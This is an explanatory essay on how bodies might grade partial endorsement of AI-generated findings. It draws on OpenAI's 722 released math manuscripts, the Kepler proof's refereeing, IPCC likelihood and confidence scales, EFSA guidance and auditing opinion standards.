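# Graded confidence statements for partly endorsing AI findings

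## What a graded statement is, and the AI results that raise the question

A graded statement tells readers, on a published scale, how strongly an organization endorses a finding. It replaces the yes-or-no decision a journal makes about a paper or an agency makes about a drug. Climate assessors, auditors and the panels that write medical guidelines have each developed such a scale, but the scales do not all measure the same thing. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in one day, far more than anyone could referee quickly, and a yes-or-no decision is poorly suited to such material.

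Mathematicians had faced this difficulty before with a single proof. In August 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than π/√18 of space, about 74%, the density of oranges stacked in a pyramid. The proof, to which his student Samuel Ferguson contributed, took some 250 pages plus about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned it to a dozen referees led by the Hungarian mathematician Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees would not be able to certify them later either, because they had run out of energy.

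The *Annals* still published the paper in 2005, but without giving readers the 99% figure. Its editors instead gave a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees check the human part in the usual way and may leave the computer part without a line-by-line check. *Discrete & Computational Geometry* printed the full proof in 2006 with a foreword that did describe the reviewers' confidence. Its guest editors wrote that the reviewers were strongly convinced that the approach was essentially correct, and that people could hardly check every step of such a proof reliably.

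Hales had meanwhile begun the Flyspeck project in 2003 to remove the doubt by translating the proof into languages that the proof-checking programs HOL Light and Isabelle can verify step by step. By the time the team finished in August 2014, the theorem had been in print in the *Annals* for nine years without the journal describing its standing as exactly as the referees had. Hales and colleagues published their account of the project in 2017 as *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*.

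A *finding* is a claim that somebody puts forward as a result, such as the Kepler theorem, an effect size or a prediction. An *endorsing body* is the panel, academy, journal, agency or firm that puts its name to a statement about a finding. In the Kepler case it was the *Annals*. The referees' 99% came close to being a *graded statement*, but the journal kept it out of the paper, and outsiders had no published scale showing what the figure covered. Flyspeck produced a *formalisation*, a translation of the proof into a language in which a program can check every step. The most important such language for the recent AI results is Lean.

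### The release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts into a public GitHub repository. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an unreleased internal model. They fall into 372 families. A family can contain a main result together with companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis, which states that the Riemann zeta function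 has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports, citing *Scientific American*, that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, and that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt. By comparison, a dozen referees had spent years checking Hales's one proof without finishing.

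Lean covers part of the gap. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported the repository's own figure that about 42% of the principal results had a formalisation. Earlier, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative had told the news site Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about 50% of the results without full verification. By these figures, about 58% of the principal results lacked a Lean proof, but only about half of all results lacked full verification. Either the two percentages count different things or some results were counted as fully verified by another route, and neither report explains which.

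On 7 October, a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three concerns Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a topic in algebraic geometry closely related to the Hodge conjecture. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation.

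That makes 17 of 722, or about 2.4%, in the first days. This figure counts only the errors found by then, and some of the revisions may have been cosmetic, so it should not be read as an error rate. The blogger thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, places the three withdrawn manuscripts in a cluster without Lean proofs, where one would expect errors. But the three share one sign error, so they count as a single observation. Accounts also differ on who caught it. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The difference matters for deciding how much weight to give the company's own checks.

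A reader who opens one manuscript can see whether it has a Lean formalisation and whether it has been corrected, because OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public. The three withdrawn papers carry a notice that explains the gap. Beyond that, the reader has only a general warning that the results are at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones may have problems. OpenAI describes the whole collection as raw research data rather than polished papers.

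This is honest, but it is a poor scale. A proof without a Lean file may have been read carefully by a specialist, reviewed by a second model, or not checked at all. Information about how a proof was produced doesn't resolve this. For an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* found metadata that named the model, the software framework and a running time of one week. Such metadata is useful to someone who wants to repeat the work, but it gives a referee little help in judging the proof.

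Outside readers have so far examined only a sample of the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 linked to his field, number theory; seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, Infobae reports, citing *New Scientist*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Correctness and readability are separate properties, and a body that could only label a proof "accepted" or "rejected" could not tell its readers when a proof was correct but unreadable.

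No independent party has endorsed the collection as a whole. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the mathematicians' advisory group OpenAI consulted said its part in the release did not validate the results. The Clay Mathematics Institute did respond to the September claim that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion for which the institute awards a million-dollar prize. It called the problem "apparently" solved and said that the proof still needed analysis and verification.

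### Four things a grade may describe

"Apparently" is a kind of grade, but a poor one, because it could mean that the proof is probably right, that the grounds for thinking so are still thin, that the checking is incomplete, or that the institute is telling people not to expect payment yet. The same four matters appear together in the refereeing of the Kepler proof.

| What the grade describes | The question it answers | The Kepler proof in 2003 |
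|---|---|---|
| Probability that the finding is true | How likely is it to be right? | 99%, in the referees' judgement |
| Quality of the basis | How good are the grounds for that judgement? | Years of study by a dozen specialists; weaker for the computer calculations |
| Checking done | Who examined which parts, and how? | Referees examined the proof at length but could not certify all the calculations |
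| Action advised | What should a reader do with it? | Publish, the editors decided |

The entries in the last column happen to point in roughly the same direction, but they need not. Suppose a body gives each of two manuscripts a 90% chance of being correct. Three specialists have read the first and found a single step they could not follow. Nobody has read the second, but nine in ten of the model's earlier proofs on similar problems have held up. The two figures therefore rest on very different evidence. An hour's work by a good referee could change the second figure a lot, but would probably change the first less, because three specialists have already spent many hours on that manuscript.

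A statement of the checking done is less ambitious, since it only records what people or programs did and makes no forecast. A clerk could confirm the statement "Lean accepts the formal version, and no one has read the manuscript," and a body that does not understand the mathematics can make it truthfully. But readers must then decide for themselves how confident to be in the finding, and most of them are less able to do so than the body was.

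Advice about how to act on a finding depends partly on the stakes, which have no bearing on whether the finding is true. A graduate student choosing what to work on next can reasonably build on a theorem with a 90% chance of being right, but a standards agency can't if its encryption scheme would fail were the theorem false. Conversely, if a treatment is cheap and harmless and the disease is deadly, a panel may recommend it on evidence that the panel itself would call weak. A reader who sees only the recommendation may then think the evidence is stronger than the panel believes it is.

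Only a probability can be well or badly *calibrated*. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims given those probabilities turn out to be true. If a body labels 200 manuscripts "95% likely to be correct", about ten of them should fail. If 30 fail, the body was overconfident, and if none does, it was probably too cautious. A single case is almost no evidence of calibration. Flyspeck showed that Hales's theorem was true, but this fits a stated probability of 80% nearly as well as one of 99%, so nobody can say whether the referees had chosen the right number.

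A collection of several hundred manuscripts may in time become a much better test, but for now it has two problems. First, manuscripts within a family depend on one another, so one mistake can invalidate several at once, as the sign error did, and the 722 manuscripts amount to many fewer than 722 independent trials. Second, OpenAI chose what to publish. Sutherland wants the company to also release the problems the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's own count. For calibration, it would be even more useful to know how often the model announced a proof that someone found to be wrong before publication, because readers could then judge how far to trust the model's claims before anyone has screened them.

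### Two invented cases

The real manuscripts differ too much from one another, and their status changes too often, to give every scale the same test. Two invented cases, which don't describe any actual paper or drug, will work better as a test.

**The unread proof.** An AI system produces a manuscript presented as a proof of an open conjecture, together with a formal version in Lean. Lean accepts the formal version, but no mathematician has read the whole manuscript. This is roughly the reverse of the situation in 2005 with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, when the argument had human readers but no program had checked all of it. The Lean result gives very strong grounds for believing the statement as the Lean file expresses it, but the manuscript's statement or argument may differ from the formal version. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*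 points out that mathematicians still have to judge a result's assumptions and significance after formal verification.

An AI system searches the medical literature, extracts the figures from 12 trials, pools them and concludes that a drug lowers deaths by 20%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 33%. An expert panel has checked the figures from three of the trials against the original reports. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the drug, the estimate means that 80 would die with it, with an interval from 67 to 95.

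The interval expresses only part of the uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true effect in 95% of repetitions, provided that the data are right and the statistical model fits. It does not account for the possibility that an AI system misread a table, counted the same patients twice or overlooked a thirteenth trial that found no benefit.

The panel's recheck gives only limited evidence about some of those risks. If the panel drew its three trials at random and the system had garbled exactly one of the 12, the chance that the panel missed it is 9 in 12, or 75%. With two garbled trials, the chance of missing both is about 55% (120 of the 220 possible draws of three), and with four, the chance of missing them all is about 25%. How much a garbled trial matters depends on its size, since one large trial can largely determine a pooled estimate. The panel also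 has no equivalent of Lean, because no program can take the 12 trial reports and certify that the drug lowers deaths by a fifth.

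## Stating likelihood and confidence separately, as the IPCC does

The panel members in the drug case may think that the drug probably saves lives but that they have checked too little to be comfortable saying so. With a single grade, they have to choose between "probable", which leaves out how few trials they rechecked, and "uncertain", which leaves out that they expect the drug to work. With two scales, they can write that the drug probably lowers deaths and that the evidence for this is limited.

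As with the two manuscripts that each had a 90% chance of being correct, readers can use the judgement about the evidence to gauge how far the estimate may move. Suppose 9 of one AI model's 10 earlier proofs held up, as did 900 of another's 1,000. Going by the record alone, the next proof from either model has a 90% chance of being right. If each model then fails three times in a row, the first model's success rate drops to 69% (9 in 13), while the second's is still about 90% (900 in 1,003).

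A separate scale for the evidence also lets a panel record unease about its grounds without lowering the probability it publishes. Without that scale, a panel that believes a finding is 90% likely but is uneasy about its grounds may be tempted to publish 70% to be safe, and readers could not tell whether it doubted the finding or only its own preparation.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 member governments, grades its findings on two scales, one for likelihood and one for confidence.

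### How the 2010 guidance works

The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines *confidence* as a qualitative judgement of how valid a finding is, based on the evidence and the degree of agreement. It defines *likelihood* as a probability, which authors may derive from statistics, model runs or expert judgement.

Before grading any findings, authors decide where they will describe a range of views and where they need a collective one. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. For every key finding, the chapter must also contain a "traceable account", which describes the evidence and reasoning that led to the grade.

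Authors then rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, looking at its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. The combination determines what they may publish:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood, if possible | Confidence or likelihood |
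| Medium agreement | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |
| Low agreement | Only the evidence and agreement ratings | No specific instruction | Confidence or likelihood, if possible |

When authors can't assign a confidence level or a likelihood, they publish their ratings of evidence and agreement instead, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement". The instructions don't cover three of the nine combinations, including the ordinary one of medium evidence and medium agreement.

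The five levels of confidence are very low, low, medium, high and very high. Confidence rises with better evidence and more agreement, but no formula assigns a level to each cell of the table, so two teams can rate the same cell differently without breaking a rule. Authors should use "low" and "very low" only for matters of major concern, and should explain why they include those findings.

What authors may state also depends on how much they know about the quantity. If nobody can tell whether the invented drug helps or harms, the panel should assign no confidence level and only describe the evidence and agreement. If the panel knows only the direction of the effect or its order of magnitude, it should give a confidence level where it can. If it can give a range, such as a fall in deaths of 5% to 33%, it should attach a likelihood where possible. If it can work out the probability of an outcome,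 it should state that probability, and if it has a full probability distribution, it should show the distribution or its percentiles. Authors who state a probability or a distribution should already have high or very high confidence, and they need not mention it.

The likelihood scale has seven standard terms. Authors may also use the three starred terms, which come from the previous assessment, when appropriate.

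| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges overlap on purpose. A finding with a probability of 99.5% is virtually certain, but it is also very likely and likely. "Likely" therefore covers anything from about 66% to 100%. Authors should choose the most informative wording, so a reader may guess that a "likely" finding fell short of "very likely", but the definitions do not guarantee it. The boundaries are also deliberately fuzzy. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer figures to words when authors know enough to write, for example, "90–95%". They also note evidence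 that readers interpret such words differently depending on how bad the outcome would be.

"About as likely as not" is easy to misuse. It means a probability between one third and two thirds, and a body needs some grounds for claiming that. A body that doesn't know how likely a finding is should report limited evidence and low agreement instead.

Finally, authors may state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. Governments can dispute what counts as overwhelming, because they approve the summary of each report line by line. The book chapter *Uncertainty* (2022) describes the summer 2021 approval meeting for the physical-science report, where Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence on human influence. After the working group's co-chair called the sentence a statement of fact, the meeting kept it, with wording that named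 the warming of the atmosphere, ocean and land. Germany wanted stronger wording on another finding and asked why it was only "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface. The authors answered that natural variability can be high in the near term. According to the chapter, the Saudi delegation used the demand for calibrated wording to slow the meeting down. An endorsing body whose members have a stake in the finding will probably face similar disputes over its grades.

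The IPCC's guidance leaves less room for "probably true, on thin evidence" than the general case for two scales would suggest. In most cases authors publish either a likelihood or a confidence level, and a likelihood normally presupposes high confidence. They may omit the confidence level only if it is high or very high, so they must state it when a likelihood has weaker support. The IPCC's 2013 report on the physical science gave both for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It rated sensitivity as likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and as very unlikely above 6°C, with medium confidence. Somebody planning for the worst case can see from the second confidence level that the estimate of the extreme has weaker support than the estimate of the middle.

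### Earlier guidance, and the Seventh Assessment

In the IPCC's First Assessment Report (1990), only Working Group I, which covers the physical science, used uncertainty language, and it used probabilities. Working Group II, which covers impacts, added qualitative confidence statements in the Second. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000 for the Third, but authors applied it differently from chapter to chapter. The guidance for the Fourth (IPCC, 2005) still let authors keep a different approach where their literature used one, provided they related it to the common scales where possible. Under that guidance, "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so the confidence scale was in effect a second probability scale alongside the likelihood scale.

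In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that all three working groups describe the amount of evidence and the level of agreement in words, as Working Group III, which covers mitigation, had done. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the new note was meant to distinguish the scales more clearly and make their use more consistent. In the note, the IPCC removed the numbers from the confidence levels and told authors not to read confidence as a probability.

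The Sixth Assessment used the same note. Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC had left it unchanged since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the scales were still hard to tell apart.

The Seventh Assessment appears to be using the 2010 note too. *Background material* (IPCC, 2026), a steering committee's briefing for two workshops in Reading, England, in February 2026, cites the note as the basis for confidence statements and mentions no successor. In March 2026, according to the IPCC, governments postponed a review of its principles and procedures. A new note might not have to wait for that review, since the 2010 note came out of a meeting of the working groups. But the IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October 2026, so a new scale would now reach authors in the middle of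 their work.

Miersch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement that nobody else could replicate. For research on the measured effects of past policies, they propose that authors derive confidence from systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a stated method.

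### AI in IPCC assessments

In February 2025, the governments approved a workshop on assessment methods, including AI, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Climate research now roughly doubles every five to six years, and the workshop's 2026 briefing describes it as physically impossible to review by hand. The briefing, which the IPCC has neither reviewed nor endorsed, states firmly that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings.

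The briefing's reasons for keeping the rating with people vary in strength. One is that a rating draws on expert knowledge that researchers may not have published yet. This is a handicap for a system that works only from the literature, but access to experts would reduce it. Another is that general-purpose language models tend to be overconfident, which an assessment body could measure and correct for. The briefing also says that AI's limits are built into its architecture and that models cannot reason about genuinely new situations. OpenAI's manuscripts on open mathematical problems cast some doubt on that last claim, although people have checked only some of them. Accountability may be a better reason, since authors have to defend each grade before governments.

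The IPCC's current rules on AI use are stricter than the technology requires. In October 2025, its working groups issued guidance for the special report on cities, the first product of the Seventh Assessment. Under this guidance, authors remain fully responsible for their text. They may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organizing data if they document and verify the results, but they should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its AI use, and technical staff check the submitted material.

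These rules apply only to the cities report. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) notes that a comprehensive policy would need the consensus of the member governments. Consensus may be slow to come, since the governments failed in October 2026, for the sixth time, to agree on when to publish the assessment's reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

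Buck and colleagues also warn that many readers will get IPCC findings through a chatbot, which may dilute the wording on confidence and likelihood. For example, "likely (medium confidence)" could become "scientists expect". In another of their scenarios, groups with an agenda use AI to produce rival assessments from the same literature, and the IPCC has to explain why its grades deserve more trust.

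All of this concerns AI that assists human graders, so it offers little help to a body that must grade an AI system's own result. The climate models and satellite data that the IPCC assesses already involve AI. The briefing asks how a finding generated in 2026 can remain reproducible in 2029 if the company behind the model has since replaced it, but leaves that question to the workshop.

### What higher confidence does to a probability

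The 2010 note does not explain how a reader should act on a pair such as "likely, medium confidence". Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill offered a formal answer in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability, and Decision* (2017). They represent the state of knowledge as nested probability ranges, one for each level of confidence, with wider ranges for higher confidence.

Suppose a panel puts the probability that a theorem is true at 0.7 to 0.8 with low confidence, and at 0.5 to 0.9 with high confidence. The wider range claims less, so the same evidence supports it more firmly, though this may look backwards because people associate high confidence with precision. Similarly, a witness may be unsure that a man was between 40 and 45 but sure that he was between 30 and 60. Better evidence narrows the range at every confidence level. If three specialists read the proof and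 found nothing wrong, the panel might be able to say 0.7 to 0.8 with high confidence.

Which range a reader should use depends on the stakes. Suppose that a graduate student who builds on the theorem saves three months if it is true and loses four if it is false. With probability *p* that it is true, her expected gain in months is

3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 4,

which is positive when *p* is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Her stakes are modest, so she uses the low-confidence range. Even at its lower end, 0.7, she expects to gain 0.9 months, and she goes ahead.

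Suppose a company would save $3 million if the theorem were true and lose $4 million if it were false. Its break-even probability is also 0.57, but with this much at risk it wants high confidence, so it must use the range from 0.5 to 0.9. If it judges the plan by the worst probability in that range, 0.5, it would expect to lose half a million dollars and should wait. With a single probability of 0.75, the student and the company would both have gone ahead, because multiplying all gains and losses by the same factor does not change the sign of the expected gain.

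This is a sensible division of work because users don't need to understand the proof and the panel doesn't need to know who they are. But the panel has to publish more than one range, whereas IPCC authors usually give one likelihood with one confidence level, stated or implied. A reader who needs more certainty than that has no wider range to use. Users must also decide how much confidence they need for a given stake and how cautious to be within the range. A company that took the middle of the range, 0.7, would expect to gain $900,000 and would go ahead.

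### The case for a single probability

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, took a different approach in its 2018 *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*. Its assessors list the sources of uncertainty and then express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability. That probability includes doubts about the data, the model and the quality of the studies. EFSA's verbal scale resembles the IPCC's, but its main bands don't overlap. "Likely" means 66–90% and "very likely" means 90–95%. Experts who can't settle on one figure may give a range. Assessors also list any sources of uncertainty they could not quantify and state what they assumed about them.

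The drug shows how this works. If one reads the interval of 5% to 33% as a statement of probability and starts with no leaning either way, the chance that the drug lowers deaths at all is about 99.4%. That figure assumes correct data. Suppose the panel sees a 20% chance of errors so serious that the pooled result is worthless, in which case it would fall back to an even chance. The overall probability is then

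0.8 × 0.994 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.895.

Because of its doubts about the extraction, the panel has lowered its rating of the drug from "virtually certain" to the top of EFSA's "likely". A doctor can use 90% directly, but has to guess what "99%, medium confidence" implies for a patient. And if weak evidence ought to make the doctor less willing to rely on the drug, it should lower the probability. EFSA's approach also gives the panel a figure it can test against later events.

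Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US intelligence agencies' standard for analytic writing, analysts state how likely an event is and, separately, how much confidence they have in the basis for that judgement. Confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. IPCC reports routinely combine them, with the confidence level in brackets after the finding. The two scales also define "likely" differently, as 55–80% in the directive and at least 66% in the IPCC's.

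Defenders of separate scales can reply to EFSA that readers can no longer tell what the 90% is based on, and so how easily new evidence could change it. EFSA's side can answer this well by stating that sensitivity as a probability too. The panel could write that it sees a 10% chance that rechecking the other nine trials would bring its figure below 50%, which is more informative than "medium confidence".

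But the panel can only write this if it has some idea of what it might find. In the Fourth Assessment's treatment of the polar ice sheets, according to *Uncertainty*, the IPCC left out rapid changes in ice flow and said so. A probability that covered everything would have required a number for a process the IPCC did not feel able to assess, but one that left the process out could mislead someone deciding how high to build a levee. EFSA's list of unquantified uncertainties is meant for such cases and serves partly as a confidence scale, so the two camps are closer in practice than in principle. A single probability is better when a body can put rough numbers on its doubts. When it can't, a separate statement about the evidence is more honest than a made-up number.

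### The two invented cases in IPCC terms

Twelve trials would usually be a good body of evidence for the drug, but all the figures passed through one AI system and the panel has rechecked only a quarter of the trials, so "medium evidence" seems fair. Agreement is high if the panel's members wrote down similar judgements before they met. With medium evidence and high agreement, the panel can give a confidence level or a likelihood where possible, and could write "The drug likely lowers deaths (medium confidence)." On a strict reading of the note, it should not give a likelihood until its confidence is high, and would write only that it has medium confidence that the drug lowers deaths. The version with the likelihood is more useful and follows the precedent of the climate-sensitivity statement. The panel should not give "a fall of 5% to 33%" a likelihood of 95%, because that figure leaves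 out possible extraction errors.

The unread proof needs more than one grade. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to grade a finding separately from any other finding on which it depends, and here the claim that the conjecture is proved depends on whether the Lean statement really expresses the conjecture. The body could write:

- Lean accepts the formal version. This is a fact and needs no qualifier.
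- If the formal statement expresses the conjecture, and the file adds no assumptions of its own, the conjecture is virtually certain to be true.
- There is limited evidence that the formal statement expresses the conjecture.
- There is limited evidence that the argument in the manuscript is correct.

The last two lines lack a rating for agreement, and the body cannot honestly give one. No mathematician has read the whole manuscript. "High agreement" would be misleading because it would reflect only the view of the system that wrote the manuscript. "Low agreement" would be just as misleading, because it suggests that experts have looked at the proof and disagreed.

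Asking several copies of the system for their opinion helps much less than it seems to. Suppose a proof has an even chance of being valid, and an AI reviewer gives the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the proof is valid or not. Its approval raises the chance that the proof is valid to 80%. If five such reviewers err independently and all approve, the odds that the proof is valid rise to 1,024 to 1 (4⁵ to 1). If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 80%. If they share a single verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, approval by all five raises the chance to about 85%. With a hundred such copies, it falls back to 80%, because unanimous approval from so many is almost always a shared verdict.

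Human experts also share textbooks and fashions, so their agreement is never fully independent evidence. But they usually differ in training and in the cases they have worked on, and the 2010 guidance relies on that without stating it. The guidance includes independence in its description of robust evidence, but not in its description of agreement. The advice to write down opinions before a discussion does little for copies of one model, since their common errors can come from shared training. A model from another company may differ more, though it has probably learned from much of the same literature. Until the body finds a reviewer whose mistakes are likely to be different, it should write "agreement not assessed". For the third line of the grade, that reviewer could be one mathematician who compares the Lean statement with the conjecture.

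## Stating what was checked and what was not, as auditors do

"Agreement not assessed" describes the body's own work, not the theorem. Company auditors write whole reports from such statements. They state what they examined and what they could not, then give an opinion in one of four standard forms, none of which includes a probability.

The best argument for copying auditors is that a body knows what it did much better than it knows whether a finding is true. The panel in the drug case is certain that it rechecked three of the 12 trials, while its 90% chance that the drug works depends partly on a guess about how badly the AI system garbled the rest. A report on the work also stays accurate for longer. If somebody finds a mistake in the ninth trial next year, the panel will still have rechecked three. And an outsider can test the report immediately by opening the panel's files and repeating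 a check, whereas testing the panel's probabilities requires many findings and may take years. But a body that did almost nothing can report that just as truthfully, so auditors also have rules on how much work an opinion requires.

### Four opinions from two questions

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets auditing standards that many countries have adopted. Under its *International Standard on Auditing 700 (Revised)*, an auditor who concludes that the accounts follow the accounting rules in all material respects gives an *unmodified opinion*, informally called a clean opinion. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably influence decisions that readers base on the accounts.

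The other three opinions come from the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*. The auditor chooses among them based on whether the problem is a misstatement or missing evidence, and whether its effects are *pervasive*. Effects are pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, if they could make up a substantial part of the accounts, or if they concern a disclosure that is fundamental to understanding the accounts.

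| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If a retailer values the stock in one warehouse at £5 million but could sell it for only £2 million, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for the effects of" the overvaluation. If a fire had destroyed the warehouse's records instead, the auditor would accept the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the loss, where "possible" means that nobody has found an error. If the retailer had left its largest subsidiary out of the accounts, nearly every line would be wrong, and the auditor would give an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts do not present a fair picture. If the fire had destroyed all the sales records,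 the auditor would disclaim an opinion.

An auditor needs as much evidence for an adverse opinion as for a clean one, because the auditor has to show that the accounts are wrong. A disclaimer means only that the auditor could not get enough evidence. A journal that can only accept or reject a manuscript would reject it in both situations, so outsiders may think a finding is false when reviewers were just unable to check it.

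Two other IAASB rules would matter to a body that grades AI findings. If a company's managers block access to evidence and the possible effects on the accounts are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole also must not give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because readers could rely on that part too much.

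An auditor can also draw attention to something without changing the opinion, under a companion standard, ISA 706. An *emphasis-of-matter paragraph* points to something that readers need to know and that the company has already disclosed properly, such as a major lawsuit with an uncertain outcome. The auditor must state that the opinion is not modified, and may not use the paragraph in place of a qualification. An *other-matter paragraph* covers something outside the accounts that helps readers understand the audit. A reviewer could similarly accept a mathematical proof and emphasize that it assumes an unproved conjecture, as long as the manuscript states the assumption openly, since hiding it would be a misstatement.

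These categories are stable. The IAASB's *Narrow Scope Amendments* (2025) concern which companies count as publicly traded and do not change the four opinions. In Britain, the audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), revised its *ISA (UK) 700* in May 2026 for accounting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026.

The audit categories suit accounts better than proofs, as the Kepler proof shows. Its referees found no fatal error, so an adverse opinion would have been wrong. But the whole theorem depends on the calculations they could not certify, so the missing evidence was pervasive. Audit rules would have required the *Annals* to disclaim an opinion on a proof that its referees thought 99% certain. A qualified opinion works when the rest of a finding can stand without the doubtful part, as when a manuscript proves five separate theorems and nobody has checked the fifth.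 In a single chain of deductions, one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion.

### How much work lies behind an opinion

An auditor who publishes no probability still needs one to plan the work. Auditors must reduce *audit risk*, the chance of giving a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "acceptably low" level, which the standards don't quantify. The risk depends on how likely the accounts are to contain a material misstatement before the audit and how likely the audit is to miss it. In the simplest model, audit risk is the product of these two probabilities.

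Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets of accounts contain a material misstatement, and auditors miss one in eight of those. They give 50 wrong clean opinions, an audit risk of 5%, and 600 correct ones. A reader would want to know the share of clean opinions that are wrong, which is 50 of 650, or 7.7%. If the auditors did less work and missed half of the misstatements, 200 of 800 clean conclusions would be wrong, or 25%.

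*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an auditor's work gives a reader, and it comes in two levels. Audits of annual accounts give *reasonable assurance*, which is high but not absolute. For other subjects, such as a company's emissions or internal controls, practitioners can also offer *limited assurance* under the IAASB's general standard, ISAE 3000 (Revised). They may instead carry out *agreed-upon procedures*, where they agree on a list of checks with the client beforehand and report what each one showed.

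| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Detailed tests, enough to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low | Fewer tests, often mainly questions to staff and comparisons of figures | Only the checks on the agreed list |
| Typical wording | "In our opinion", the report is fair in all material respects | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement | "We compared these figures with the invoices and found two differences" |
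| Who draws the conclusion | The practitioner | The practitioner, in a negative form | The reader |

In a limited-assurance engagement, a practitioner who notices a sign of a material misstatement must do more work until the matter is clear. The work must also be enough to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than an inconsequential amount. Limited assurance covers a wide range between that minimum and reasonable assurance, so two reports with identical conclusions may rest on very different amounts of checking. The practitioner therefore has to summarize the procedures and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable-assurance engagement, although readers may still miss the difference.

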